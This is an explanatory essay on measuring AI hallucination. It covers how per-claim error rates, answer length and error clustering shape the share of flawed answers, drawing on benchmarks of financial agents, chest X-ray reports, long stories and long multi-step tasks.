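OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, especially at very low reasoning settings. It says the test is meant to capture cases especially prone to hallucination, so the rates should be much higher than in everyday use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), said more generally that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the card how it ran its evaluations.

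Both changes to the test push *R* towards saturation. The basic formula predicts that 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers in the August 2025 data contain at least one false claim, although only 4.8% contained a major one. Harder prompts raise the rate further. The same proportional cut in false claims would therefore produce a smaller proportional fall in *R* on the new test than on the old one.

The choice of conversations may also favour the newest model, Astra. OpenAI selected conversations in which earlier models had made mistakes. If some of those mistakes came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test overrepresents questions that Sol tends to get wrong, but OpenAI did not select for Astra's mistakes. Astra could then do better even if the two models were equally accurate on ordinary questions.

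Without a claim count, readers also can't tell whether Astra makes fewer errors because its claims are more accurate or because it makes fewer claims. The card's health results offer indirect evidence, since Astra's and Sol's answers there were about the same length. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' use of chatbots, Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and Sol's 3,228. On the general HealthBench test, the averages were 1,760 and 1,764. If answer lengths were also similar in the flagged conversations, shorter answers explain little of the improvement.

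Compounding has much less effect on how often the model repeats the flagged error, because adding claims to an answer gives the model more chances to make some error, but not that particular one. A model can also avoid the mistake by leaving the subject out, so a lower repetition rate does not prove that it has learned the correct fact.

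## Longer answers with the same share of false claims

The response-level rate *R* depends on how accurate the claims are and how many there are. If 4% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 34% chance of containing at least one false claim. With 20 claims the chance is 56%, with 40 it is 80%, and with 80 it is 96%.

### Kimi K3's answers to financial questions

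*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI agents on 230 real financial requests, most of them in Chinese. Each agent combined a language model with a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools such as web search. The requests included a question about whether the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ are two different funds, and a request for a full valuation of a food company. There were no reference answers, so the researchers checked the claims in the agents' answers one by one.

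A language model split each answer into factual claims, leaving out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. An auditing model then checked whether the agent's trace (its record of search results, data and calculations) supported each claim. It also judged whether each claim was true, and searched for outside evidence if the trace was not enough.

A claim is unconfirmed if the trace does not support it and the auditor either finds evidence against it or cannot tell whether it is true. For example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote that Pop Mart's shares had risen 16.6% since the start of the year. The data it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%, so the auditor marked the claim as hallucinated. Kimi K3 also wrote that core property assets yield 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high. The auditor could neither confirm nor refute that exact range, so it marked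 the claim as unverified.

Zhou and colleagues sorted Kimi K3's answers into four groups by number of claims. In the group with the fewest claims, 43% of answers contained at least one unconfirmed claim, compared with 81% in the group with the most. The share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% in all four groups, so a large increase in *p* cannot explain the rise.

Most of these claims were not shown to be false. Across all of Kimi K3's answers, 3.80% of claims were unverified and 0.45% were hallucinated. The measure also leaves out 23 false claims that Kimi K3 took from a source, because the trace supports them. By comparison, about 75 claims were hallucinated.

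The formula correctly predicts that *R* rises but overestimates it. Kimi K3 averaged 72.9 claims per answer. At that length, even the lowest share of unconfirmed claims in the four groups, 3.6%, gives a 93% chance of at least one unconfirmed claim. The group with the most claims must average more than 72.9, so the formula predicts a rate above 93% for it, but the measured rate was 81%. For all answers together, the formula predicts 96%, but the measured rate was 60.9%. The prediction is much closer for hallucinated claims alone, at 28% against a measured 22.2%. Unconfirmed claims are probably concentrated in fewer answers than they would be if they occurred independently.

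The auditor's own mistakes also add up over a long answer. It agreed with financial experts on about 92% of the claims they reviewed. If it wrongly marked just 1% of a perfect model's claims as unconfirmed, about half of that model's 73-claim answers would appear to contain an error, and the proportion would rise with length as it does for real errors.

### A more accurate model with a higher *R*

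A new model can make a smaller share of false claims than the old one and still produce a larger share of answers that contain at least one. Suppose *p*, the share of claims that are false, falls from 5% to 4% while the average answer grows from 20 claims to 30. If errors are independent, *R*, the share of answers with at least one false claim, rises from 64% to 71%. At the new accuracy, *R* would have fallen only if answers had 25 claims or fewer. In general, *R* falls only if *p* shrinks by a larger factor than the number of claims grows.

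The longer answers may still be more useful. They contain 28.8 true claims on average instead of 19, and 1.2 false ones instead of 1. A model can also lower *R* by writing less. If *p* rises from 5% to 6% but the answers shrink from 20 claims to 10, *R* falls from 64% to 46%, even though a larger share of the claims is false.

Zhou and colleagues ran the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in several harnesses, and their results include a real case of this kind. A smaller share of the model's claims was unconfirmed in Pi than in WorkBuddy, but the model made three times as many claims per answer in Pi, and more of its answers contained an unconfirmed claim. The table adds three other agents, with their ranks among the 18 in brackets, where rank 1 is the lowest rate.

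| Model and harness | Claims per answer | Unconfirmed claims | Predicted *R* | Answers with an unconfirmed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 126.8 | 1.98% (4) | 92% | 66.5% (14) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, WorkBuddy | 41.6 | 2.69% (8) | 68% | 44.3% (8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Pi | 49.2 | 3.52% (10) | 83% | 24.8% (4) |
| Kimi K3, Kimi | 72.9 | 4.25% (12) | 96% | 60.9% (12) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DSH | 46.6 | 6.70% (15) | 96% | 47.4% (10) |

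When agents are ranked by answers instead of claims, DeepSeek on Pi drops from fourth place to fourteenth and GPT-5.6 Sol on Pi rises from tenth to fourth, the two largest moves. Fourteen of the 18 agents move by two places or fewer, so the choice of measure matters most for agents with unusually long answers or unusually concentrated errors.

If only hallucinated claims count, the DeepSeek agent on Pi also had a lower share of false claims than the one on WorkBuddy (0.62% against 0.92%), but more of its answers contained at least one (41.7% against 27.4%). The formula predicts 55% of answers for Pi and 32% for WorkBuddy, so it gets the order right but overestimates both.

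Length does not explain every change in the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol on DSH made about 3.1 unconfirmed claims per answer and DeepSeek on Pi made about 2.5, so the formula gives Sol a higher *R* than DeepSeek, but Sol's *R* was lower in the test.

### Chest X-ray reports

In answers about chest X-rays, the error rate rises even more steeply with length, but much of the rise comes from differences between the questions. Wang and Li (2026) tested six AI systems on 856 X-rays in *HalluCXR*. They asked each system to describe everything visible in the image, say whether a particular finding was present, and list the diagnoses that could explain the image. A keyword program compared the 15,408 answers with findings from the radiologists' reports.

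Wang and Li divided the answers into five groups by length. From the shortest group to the longest, the shares of answers with at least one error were 59.1%, 34.6%, 74.7%, 92.9% and 97.3%. Answers in the shortest group had 55 to 173 characters, and those in the longest had at least 1,881.

The high rate among the shortest answers comes largely from one system, BiomedCLIP, which compares the image with a fixed list of findings and reports those that match closely enough, rather than writing prose. Its answers averaged about 80 to 130 characters, depending on the question, and could make up as much as five-sixths of the shortest group. Of all its answers, 61.9% contained an error, and it left out real findings more often than it invented false ones. Wang and Li count an omission as a hallucination. A longer answer has more chances to state something false but fewer chances to leave something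 out, so these two effects on the rate oppose each other.

The type of question affected both length and accuracy. Answers about a particular finding averaged 299 characters, and the five systems that write prose got between 20.8% and 65.0% of them wrong. Answers to requests for possible diagnoses averaged 1,876 characters, and the same systems made errors in 96.5% to 98.8% of them. Asking for possible diagnoses encourages speculation, especially when the X-ray is normal.

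To separate these effects, Wang and Li measured how well length predicts errors within each type of question. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.782 for all answers, 0.645 for general descriptions and 0.449 for questions about a particular finding. It was 0.789 for possible diagnoses, but that may be partly because BiomedCLIP's short answers were wrong less often than the other systems' long answers.

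GPT-5.1's general descriptions were longer on average than Gemini 3 Flash's (2,084 characters against 1,229), but a smaller share of them contained an error (86.9% against 95.7%). Wang and Li do not divide the answers into claims, so their figures show how *R* varies with length but not whether *p* stays the same.

### Contradictions in long stories

In one test of fiction writing, most answers had no errors. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 2,000 prompts that asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automated checker then looked for contradictions within each story, such as a character whose green eyes are later brown. A longer story has more places for such contradictions, though they are not hallucinations in the usual sense, because a story need not match the real world.

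The average number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to length, as *np* does when *p* is constant. The correlation between length and errors was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote few short stories, so its averages at the short end are less reliable. Contradictions could have risen faster than length, because each one needs two statements and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, but most pairs in a story are presumably unrelated.

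Li and colleagues consider it unfair to compare models by errors per story, so they also report errors per 10,000 words. The models rank differently on the two measures.

| Model | Average words per story | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.711 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.09 |

If errors were independent, about 9% of GPT-4o's stories and 31% of Claude's would contain a contradiction, even though Claude made fewer errors per word. GPT-4o's share was lower because it wrote only about a seventh of what the prompts asked for. GPT-5 made as few errors per story as GPT-4o, in stories seven times as long.

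The true counts are probably higher, because the checker found 55% of the 1,000 errors that Li and colleagues planted in other stories. If it misses the same proportion at every length, the true counts would still rise in a straight line, but more steeply.

### Longer answers with fewer flagged errors

One experiment with LongFact, the set of questions that call for detailed answers, suggests the opposite. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) needed long answers to train a hallucination detector. Raising the maximum length did not make the models write more, so the researchers added an instruction to each question. One version asked for about 180 words on three numbered aspects of the subject, with four to five sentences on each.

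With the instruction added to the original questions, Mistral-Nemo-12B's hallucination rate fell from 83.6% to 12.3%, and LLaMA-3.3-70B's fell from 72.8% to 14.8%. A third model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, had not been trained to follow instructions, and its rate barely changed, from 92.9% to 90.4%. The instruction was meant to lengthen the answers, so shorter answers probably don't explain the drop in the first two models.

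A second version asked for about 750 words on ten aspects. The answers from Mistral and the larger LLaMA model became about four times as long, but the hallucination rates in the training data fell again, to 7.0% and 3.6%. If *p* had stayed the same, the formula would have predicted a large rise.

However, these rates depend on GPT-5 mini, which judged each answer as a whole from its own knowledge, without splitting it into claims or looking anything up. Fujikawa and Sato discarded an answer if GPT-5 mini first labeled it hallucinated and then changed its verdict. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched human labels on 95.3% of the answers in a different test, but Fujikawa and Sato caution that this does not establish its accuracy on LongFact.

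The lowest rate, 3.6%, is hard to believe as the share of answers with any false claim. The larger LLaMA model's longest answers averaged about 980 tokens, or 735 words, which would contain about 180 claims at the density Min and colleagues found in biographies. If errors were independent, a 3.6% rate would mean about one false claim in 5,000. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model with web search, had a higher rate in AgenticFinBench, about one hallucinated claim in 3,700. GPT-5 mini probably overlooked or excused many small errors in long answers.

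Fujikawa and Sato tentatively suggest that the instruction changed which factual claims the models made. When asked to cover several aspects of a subject, models may give general explanations instead of names and dates, and general explanations are easier to get right. Their figures cannot distinguish this effect from more lenient judging.

### What else changes with length

In most of these comparisons, the long and short answers are to different questions. Harder questions tend to need longer answers, and models are also more likely to get them wrong. Zhou and colleagues graded their requests by difficulty, from looking up a single fact to designing an investment plan. The average share of answers with a hallucinated claim across the 18 agents rose from 12.2% at the easiest level to 19.6% at the hardest. For Kimi K3, the nearly constant share of unconfirmed claims suggests that difficulty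 was not the main reason for the rise from 43% to 81%. However, the researchers warn that the link with length is not necessarily causal.

Errors can also make an answer longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that two small models' wrong answers to short factual questions tended to be longer than their right ones. Such questions usually call for a single fact, so the number of claims needed to answer them explains little of this difference. The paper suggests that a model adds detail to keep a false statement coherent, and that one error leads to others. If so, cutting the answer short would remove the later errors but not the one that caused them.

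Some scoring methods penalize length directly. The word-matching method ROUGE consistently scored answers of more than 100 tokens below the usual cutoff for a correct answer, whether or not they were right. A count of words or characters is also only a rough substitute for *n*, because repeating an answer's sentences makes it longer without adding new claims.

Asking a model to be brief changes which claims it makes as well as how many. Suppose a biography has 10 claims about well-known facts, of which 2% are false on average, and 40 about finer details, of which 8% are false. The overall share of false claims is 6.8%, and *R* is 97%. If the model shortens the biography to 10 claims and the share stays at 6.8%, the formula gives an *R* of 51%. But if the model keeps the well-known facts and drops the details, *R* falls to 18%.

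A cleaner experiment would ask a model the same questions several times, choose the requested length at random, and check every claim in each answer. It would report *p* and *n* as well as *R*, and compare the claims that appear in both the short and long versions with those that appear only in the long ones. If both groups were equally accurate, a higher *R* in the long versions would come from the number of claims. If the added claims were false more often, the model's lower accuracy on those details would also contribute.

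## False claims that come in clusters

In the financial answers in *AgenticFinBench*, false claims don't fall at random across a model's answers, as they would if errors were independent. For all 18 agents, the share of answers containing an unconfirmed claim was between 10 and 58 percentage points lower than the formula predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol on the Pi harness had the largest gap. It averaged 1.7 unconfirmed claims per answer, but only 24.8% of its answers contained any, so those answers had about seven each, compared with about two if errors were independent.

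The unconfirmed claims were also concentrated in a few questions. For each agent, the worst tenth of the questions held between 38% and 93% of them. The high figures partly reflect small counts, because an agent that makes few such claims can't spread them over many questions. GPT-6 Luna, at 93%, made only about 58 in 230 answers. If those claims had occurred independently in answers of equal length, the worst tenth would still have held about half of them. DuMate, at 38%, made about ten per answer, and under the same assumptions its worst tenth would have held only about 15%. Both agents' unconfirmed claims were therefore much more concentrated than chance would explain.

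False claims can cluster because a model does worse throughout its answers to some questions, or because one false claim makes the next claim more likely to be false. Both lower *R* for a given *p*, but they affect progress differently.

### Questions that are harder throughout

Suppose a model makes 20 claims in every answer. On half of the questions it makes no errors, and on the other half each claim has a 20% chance of being false. The average chance that a claim is false, *p*, is then 10%. Almost every answer in the harder half contains a false claim and no answer in the easier half does, so the share of answers with at least one false claim, *R*, is 49.4%. If *p* were 10% in every answer, *R* would be 87.8%.

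Now suppose a new version makes a fifth fewer false claims, so that *p* in the harder half falls from 20% to 16%. *R* falls only to 48.5%, because the harder half is saturated and the easier half has no errors to remove. Someone who saw only a flat rate near 50% might rule out saturation, since half of the answers are right. To bring *R* down to 25%, the model would have to reduce *p* in the harder half to about 3.4%.

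The table compares three models with the same average *p* of 10%.

| *p* in the easier half | *p* in the harder half | *R* | *R* after a 20% cut in both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| 5% | 15% | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| 0% | 20% | 49.4% | 48.5% |

Variation between answers always lowers *R* for a given average *p*, because the chance of a flawless answer changes more when *p* is low than when it is high. In the table, lowering *p* from 10% to 5% in one half of the answers raises that half's share of flawless answers from 12% to 36%. Raising *p* from 10% to 15% in the other half lowers its share only from 12% to 4%, so the overall share of flawless answers rises.

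In symbols, let *pᵢ* be the error rate in answer *i* and *p* the average of these rates. If errors within each answer are independent,

R = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The curve (1 − *p*)ⁿ bends upwards, so its average over different values of *pᵢ* is at least as high as its value at the average:

average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ

*R* is therefore at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the value it would have if errors were independent and the error rate were constant. For answers with two or more claims, *R* reaches this maximum only if every answer has the same error rate. At the other extreme, if a tenth of the answers contained only false claims and the rest contained only true ones, *R* would be 10%, the same as *p*.

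Differences in answer length have a similar effect, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is also convex in *n*. They probably explain part of the gap in the financial test.

Answers can also differ in quality for reasons other than difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol on Pi made no recorded tool calls for 15.2% of the financial requests, and in 14.8% of its answers no claim had support in the agent's records. Only claims without such support can count as unconfirmed, so every claim in an answer written without a search could count. The published figures don't show how many of the unconfirmed claims were in these answers. The checker can also create clusters. If it checks a biography against information about someone else with the same name, it may reject most of the claims in that answer.

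### Whether one false claim leads to another

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how often one false claim follows another. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long answers to open-ended factual questions. Claude, with web search, split the answers into claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. The main comparison uses only answers that contain both kinds of claim, to reduce the effect of topic difficulty.

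| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The relative risk is the third column divided by the second. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster". But the larger models were less likely to make a false claim, whether or not the previous claim was supported. The difference between the two columns grew from 6 percentage points for the smallest model to 20 for the next smallest, then stayed at about 21. The smallest model's relative risk was also limited by its 74% error rate after a supported claim, and could not exceed 1.35 even if every unsupported claim led to another.

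Some of the association comes from differences between topics. The 8-billion-parameter model's relative risk was 1.71 for mixed answers but 2.85 when Chakrabarti included all answers. Restricting the analysis to mixed answers doesn't remove these differences completely, since one mixed answer may contain only one false claim and another only one true claim. Suppose half of a set of long answers have an error rate of 10% and half have 50%, and errors within each answer are independent, so no error causes another. A claim is then false 43% of the time after a false claim and 24% of the time after a true one, a relative risk of 1.8.

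Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment in which a larger model from the same family served as a reference. For each possible next token *x*, the disagreement between the two models is

δ(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_reference(x)

The average of δ measures how far the smaller model's predictions are from the reference overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the disagreement varies across candidate tokens. When the smaller model gave unusually little probability to the reference's preferred token, the experiment changed the smaller model's probabilities at nearby steps, reducing the variance of δ without changing its average. The model then continued writing, and Claude checked the later claims.

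The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. The number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the models did not improve by saying much less. In the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, increasing the variance gave little or no benefit, which suggests that the direction of the change mattered. However, Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and those four models had only about 20 starting texts each.

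A narrower version changed the probabilities only between one false claim and the next, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This result is harder to interpret because Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim had originally been false. Generating the passage again without changing the probabilities would have corrected some of them, since the 8-billion-parameter model made a supported claim about half the time after an unsupported one. Chakrabarti used the same random numbers in the original and altered runs to limit this problem, but changing one token can still change the text that follows. This version also had no neutral change for comparison.

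Both versions left the error in place and changed how the model continued after it. Their results support the idea that the way a model picks its next words contributes to later false claims, but they don't show how many of those claims the model would have avoided if the earlier claim had been true.

### Editing a model's earlier errors

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) ran that kind of test on more than 50 models, using six tasks where a program can check every part of the answer. The tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A pairs with T, and C with G). Each problem has only one correct output, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement.

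Models were more accurate early in their outputs than later. They were also much less accurate after making errors. When 15% of the earlier parts were wrong, the next part was right only about half the time. As with factual claims, this association could arise because some problems are harder than others.

To separate the causes, Amit and colleagues edited the model's partial answers in the DNA task. They replaced correct letters with wrong ones or corrected errors, left the problem unchanged, and had the model rewrite a later letter. DNA suits this experiment because each correct letter depends only on the matching letter in the problem. Wrong letters earlier in the answer still made the model less accurate, and corrections made it more accurate, though by less. Errors anywhere in the earlier text had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters.

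Answer length also mattered, but 95% of its estimated effect had appeared by about the 67th letter. Accounting for earlier errors reduced the estimated effect by only about a seventh. The researchers estimated this effect statistically and did not vary length directly, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the edits.

The edits are the clearest evidence that an error can cause later ones. The general decline in accuracy is less certain, because Amit and colleagues compare outputs with the correct answer position by position. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, most of the letters after it count as wrong even if the model copied them correctly. DNA translation also requires no knowledge of the world, so although a wrong letter might make a model copy less accurately, we can't conclude that a wrong birthplace will lead it to invent an employer.

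### Errors near the end of an answer

The evidence is mixed on whether a claim's position in a factual answer affects its accuracy. Chakrabarti found that the share of unsupported claims usually rose from the beginning of an answer to the end. On the open-ended questions, it rose from an estimated 63% to 72% for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to 28% for the one with 32 billion parameters. The claim that reliability gets worse with size is based on the relative increase, which was 153% for the larger model and 14% for the smallest. But the larger model's last claims were still supported far more often than the smallest model's first ones. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the rise was between 15 and 23 percentage points, with no clear trend.

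By contrast, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of answers, although they noted that several earlier studies had found one. The answers they studied came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and covered subjects from WildHallucinations, a collection based on real conversations with chatbots. For the same model and collection, Chakrabarti estimated a rise from 45% to 87%.

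The choice of subjects may explain part of this conflict. Chakrabarti used 48 subjects and left out those that models got almost entirely right or entirely wrong. Position can make little difference for such subjects, so including them would flatten the average curve. Vazhentsev and colleagues had far more data, with 36,427 claims, but had already discarded about a fifth of the original ones, for example because a pronoun left the subject unclear. Such claims may be more common late in an answer. Their published curves also cover only answers of up to 12 claims, and the two studies used different models to judge the claims.

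Even if the error rate does rise over the course of an answer, that would not prove that early errors cause late ones. A model may begin a biography with the facts it knows best and move on to obscure details. It would then make more errors near the end even if the errors were independent of each other.

For the same average error rate, differences between claims within an answer raise *R* slightly, whereas differences between answers lower it. If every answer has ten claims with an error rate of 5% followed by ten with a rate of 15%, *R* is 88.2%, compared with 87.8% for a constant 10%. In the earlier table, the same two rates in separate answers gave 80.1%. An error rate that rises towards the end of an answer therefore can't explain why measured values of *R* are so far below the formula's predictions.

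### Errors carried through a conversation

A false claim can also affect later answers in the same conversation. In *HalluHard*, each conversation starts with a question about law, scientific research, medical guidelines or programming, and another language model then writes two follow-up questions. The tested model answers all three questions, and its input each time includes the whole conversation so far, including any mistakes in its earlier answers.

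In the first three subjects, models must cite their sources, and the rate is the share of checked claims whose cited source is wrong or doesn't support them. In programming, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package, import or function. The first rate corresponds to *p* and the second to *R*. The headline average combines them, so the 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search averages three claim-level rates and one response-level rate.

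In the three subjects with citations, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later answers. This is direct evidence that models repeat their own errors, but most of the incorrect references did not reappear. The rate may also have risen because the follow-up questions were harder. *HalluHard* did not rerun the conversations with the early errors corrected to see whether the later ones disappeared.

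In programming, the rate fell over the conversation. The researchers attribute this to narrower requests, as users moved from building a whole program to fixing one function. A narrower request may also need fewer function calls, which would lower a response-level rate even if each call were just as likely to be wrong.

The effect of a repeated error on *R* depends on what counts as one answer. If the tester grades the whole conversation, repeating a false reference raises *p* but not *R*, because the conversation already contained an error. If the tester grades each response separately, the repeated reference can raise *R* by adding an error to a response that would otherwise have been correct.

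### Why fewer false claims may not mean more flawless answers

Carried-over errors raise the average *p*, but they also concentrate false claims in answers that already have one. The two-state model from the discussion of LeCun's argument can separate these effects if it is applied to claims instead of tokens. In this version, a claim is false with probability *a* if it comes first or follows a true claim, and with probability *b* if it follows a false one. The average *p* depends on both *a* and *b*, but *R* depends only on *a*. The table applies this model to answers of 20 claims, and its last column shows the basic formula's prediction from *p*.

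| *a* | *b* | False claims per answer | *p* | *R* | *R* if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1.74 | 8.7% | 64.2% | 83.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 5.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| 2.5% | 50% | 0.91 | 4.5% | 39.7% | 60.6% |

If a developer started with the model in the first row and stopped errors from leading to others, as in the second row, the model would make 43% fewer false claims, but *R* would stay at 64.2%. If the developer instead halved the chance of a first error, as in the third row, false claims would fall by a similar amount, 48%, and *R* would fall to 39.7%.

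*R* stays the same in the second row because the improvement removes false claims only from answers that still contain another one. Saturation is not the cause, since more than a third of the answers contain no false claims.

Automatic detectors may catch the first error in a run and miss those that follow. Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, a method that compares a model's repeated answers and flags claims on which they disagree. Its average score was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that began a run. A system that deleted only high-scoring claims could therefore remove the first false claim from an answer and leave the rest. This would lower *p*, but the answer would still count as wrong.

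## Long tasks and repeated easy questions

A long task in which every step has to be right is like an answer in which every claim has to be true, so its failure rate can be saturated too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how long a task a model can finish, rather than how often it fails at tasks of a fixed length.

### The length completed half the time

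Let *p* be the chance that a model gets a single step wrong. To derive a formula, Sinha and colleagues adopt LeCun's three assumptions, that errors are constant in rate, independent and permanent. The model then completes *H* steps without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ᴴ. Setting this probability to 50% and taking logarithms gives

H × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.5

H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

Sinha and colleagues call *H* the horizon length. When the error rate *p* is small, *H* is about 0.69/*p*, which is also the half-life in tokens that LeCun's argument implies. Halving a small error rate therefore doubles the horizon whatever the starting rate, but how much it lowers the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length depends on the starting rate.

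| Chance that a step is wrong (*p*) | Length completed half the time | Failures on 100-step tasks | Failures on 1,000-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 63.4% | above 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.05% | 1,386 steps | 4.9% | 39.4% |

Suppose a developer cuts the per-step error rate *p* from 1% to 0.5%. On 1,000-step tasks, failures fall from above 99.9% to 99.3%, a change too small for most tests to detect. But the length of task that the model completes half the time doubles. The failure rate on 1,000-step tasks is the right measure for a company whose only job is that long, but a company with jobs of many lengths would find that the new model can do some that the old one usually failed, such as those with 100 steps.

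The formula also explains the paper's title. As the horizon doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the required step accuracy rises from 50% to about 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2, so progress would appear to slow on a plot of step accuracy even though the horizon doubled each time. Sinha and colleagues argue that short-task benchmarks can therefore understate progress, especially if an AI system's economic value depends on the length of the work it can finish.

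The horizon also depends on the success rate a user needs. At any small *p*, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. With *p* at 1%, a model completes 69 steps half the time, about 22 steps 80% of the time, and one step 99% of the time.

### A test of execution alone

A model can fail a long task because it chooses the wrong steps, lacks knowledge it needs, or makes a mistake while carrying out a correct plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the third kind of failure, so they supplied the plan and the knowledge.

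Each model received a list that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. For example, if "apple" is 17 and "table" is −40, the correct totals are 17 after "apple" and −23 after "table". The model has both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the list), so it only has to look up numbers and add them.

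The researchers scored the totals in two ways. Step accuracy, which corresponds to 1 − *p*, is the share of steps in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy, which corresponds to 1 − *R*, is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given step.

In the first experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to give the total without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones.

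The first turn, however, is easier than the others because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to copy one number from the list. On later turns it has to add two numbers, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues tested looking up and adding separately, and models were much more accurate on either operation alone than on the two together.

### Errors in the model's own history

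Step accuracy kept falling as the conversations went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues thought longer conversations might be harder to process whatever they contain, or the model might do worse when the conversation contains its own mistakes. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's earlier totals with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

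Both causes contributed. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its initial level, though larger models lost less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. As the researchers put more errors into the history, accuracy fell further, including in these three models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled conversation with more errors. Amit and colleagues found the same kind of effect within a single answer in their DNA experiment.

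However, self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon, because it adds errors only to runs that have already failed, just as later false claims add errors only to answers that already contain one. Qwen3-32B's limit of 15 turns must therefore come from its rate of first mistakes. Self-conditioning matters more when a user can fix an error and carry on, because the model may make several others after the first.

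Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of wrong totals as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training that rewards correct results may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, or the models may work out each turn from scratch, since the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. The models did not refer to their previous answers in the reasoning that the researchers inspected. Deleting earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

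### How many steps fit into one turn

Reasoning also let models do far more steps at once. Another experiment gave models all the words in a single turn and measured the most words a model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, could add more than 100.

The next table gives the results for four leading models of 2025. The last column is the constant error rate per step at which the formula gives 80% success for a task of that length.

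| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their equivalent error rates per step differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The two models would probably score about the same on a benchmark of a few hundred single-step questions.

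These error rates only restate the lengths. The test grades the final sum, so a model can correct a slip in its reasoning before answering. It can also add the numbers in any order or in separate groups, which many real tasks don't allow. The counts can't be compared directly with the 15 turns for Qwen3-32B, because that figure was based on a 50% success rate and the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing.

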